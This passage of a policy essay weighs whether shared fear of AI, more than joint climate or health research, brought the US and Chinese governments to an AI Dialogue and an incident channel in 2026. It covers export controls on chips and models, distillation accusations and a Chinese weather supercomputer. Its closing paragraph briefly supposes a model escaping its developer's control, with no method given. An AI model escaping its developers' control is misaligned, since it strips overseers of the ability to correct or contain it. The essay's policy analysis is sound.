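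Li's explanation for why the AI dialogues survived is more persuasive. Presidents and their envoys conducted climate cooperation between the two countries, and it shrank when Trump withdrew his support. Private foundations paid for the AI dialogues, and universities and independent institutes ran them, so no government could end them by cancelling a budget. Li adds that AI has no established scientific body like the IPCC, which leaves a gap for informal groups to fill, and that many of the people involved have known each other for years.

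He recognises that this independence has a drawback. The Americans in these dialogues rarely shape policy in Washington, where analysts who see AI mainly as a security contest have more influence. Chinese participants are closer to their government, but their American colleagues cannot always tell whether they are hearing a scientist's opinion or an official position.

Even if Li is entirely right, his essay counts against the climate argument. He finds that talks about AI lasted when talks about the climate did not, so a government that wanted lasting contact with its rival's AI experts would have done better to fund a conference on AI.

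### Chips, models and a weather computer

Current American policy treats AI as a race to win. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, contrasts this with the Biden administration, which saw a race that a country could lead but perhaps never finish. He thinks Chinese leaders see it much as Biden's officials did, as a long competition for advantage. The difference matters because a government has less reason to cut corners if it doesn't expect the race to end.

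Biden's officials still tried to hold China back by restricting the sale of advanced chips from October 2022. Bucknall and colleagues describe the purpose as protecting an American lead in AI. Trump has since loosened some of the chip rules, but in June 2026 his administration applied export controls to AI models themselves.

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, could find unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. It let selected organisations use Mythos to repair their systems, eventually reaching 150 organisations in 15 countries. None were in China, and Anthropic's chief executive turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released a version with safeguards called Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted foreign access to both models. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How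 the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, report that the government later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 but limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

This is fairly strong evidence of rivalry but weaker evidence of racing, because a government might also keep a hacking tool from foreigners out of caution.

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters.

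Ten days later the Chinese company Sugon and a centre of the China Meteorological Administration announced that their model had forecast ten days of global weather on a 5-kilometre grid in under an hour, using a Chinese-made computer called the Sugon 8000. Xinhua's *China's AI supercluster completes 10-day global forecast in under an hour* (2026) presents this as a success for Chinese software on Chinese hardware. The model is physics-based, but the computer is built for AI, and Sugon says it supports more than 500 large AI models.

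A 5-kilometre forecast takes nearly six times as much computing as one on ECMWF's 9-kilometre grid. China has good reasons to want the finer forecast, including typhoons. But it used the announcement to celebrate not needing anyone else's computer, which counts somewhat against the idea that weather science brings rivals together.

### What brought the two governments to talk

Xi Jinping and Trump agreed to set up an AI Dialogue during Xi's state visit to the United States, which ended on 25 September 2026, a week after the Sugon announcement. The Dialogue's stated purpose is to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed on a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents.

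Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of the visit, including tariff cuts worth $30 billion, work against drug trafficking, a planned memorandum on military crises and two giant pandas for the zoo in Atlanta. No item concerns joint research on climate or health. China would have had good reason to publicise such an item, since it was supporting climate cooperation that the United States had abandoned.

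The agreement had been taking shape since Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the countries would draw up a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, five weeks before the visit, the turning point. Their account fits Bessent's statement, since a model that finds flaws in any software could help criminals attack banks in either country.

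The two governments had talked about AI before Mythos existed, so it cannot be the whole explanation, though it seems to have added urgency. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent diplomats, and the talks drifted into politics and trade. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) adds that both sides promised to continue cooperating on AI after Trump and Xi met in South Korea in 2025. Trade was also improving by 2026, and leaders who are settling other disputes find it easier to talk about AI.

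Sun, a scholar at Tsinghua University, is also one of the few people close to these discussions who recommends joint research. He proposes American and Chinese pilot projects using AI for climate monitoring, disaster management and forecasting infectious diseases across borders. He expects them to bring "a modest improvement" in relations. His essay appeared in the week of the Beijing summit. Four months later, the leaders took up the part about AI risks but not the pilot projects.

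Trump and Xi met again in November, in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

Shared fear of AI therefore explains the talks better than joint research on climate and health does. Officials cited this fear, and the timing fits. Like the fear of nuclear winter, it can bring two sides to talks even if they are not friends. Joint climate and health research was shrinking or standing still in the months when the talks began. It might have helped in ways that left no record, for instance by giving scientists contacts in the other country, but the dialogues on AI safety would be a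 more likely source of such contacts.

It is less clear whether this fear will slow anyone down. Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, and each government can do that while racing the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racers slow down when their own progress raises the danger to themselves. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each side use the dialogue to explain how it tests its models and contains the risks, and then act as it thinks best. They do not want the dialogue to aim at mutual limits, and they would keep export controls off the agenda. Werbach doubts that either country would give up AI tools for cyberattacks, and so far neither government has announced giving up anything.

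The incident channel is the most concrete result. It falls under protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues judged to be among the safest areas for rivals to cooperate on. They had suggested starting with a common definition of an AI incident, which the two governments will now need. The governments will have to decide whether the definition covers a Chinese or American model that escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone abroad. A government that reported such a case would be admitting a weakness to its main competitor.
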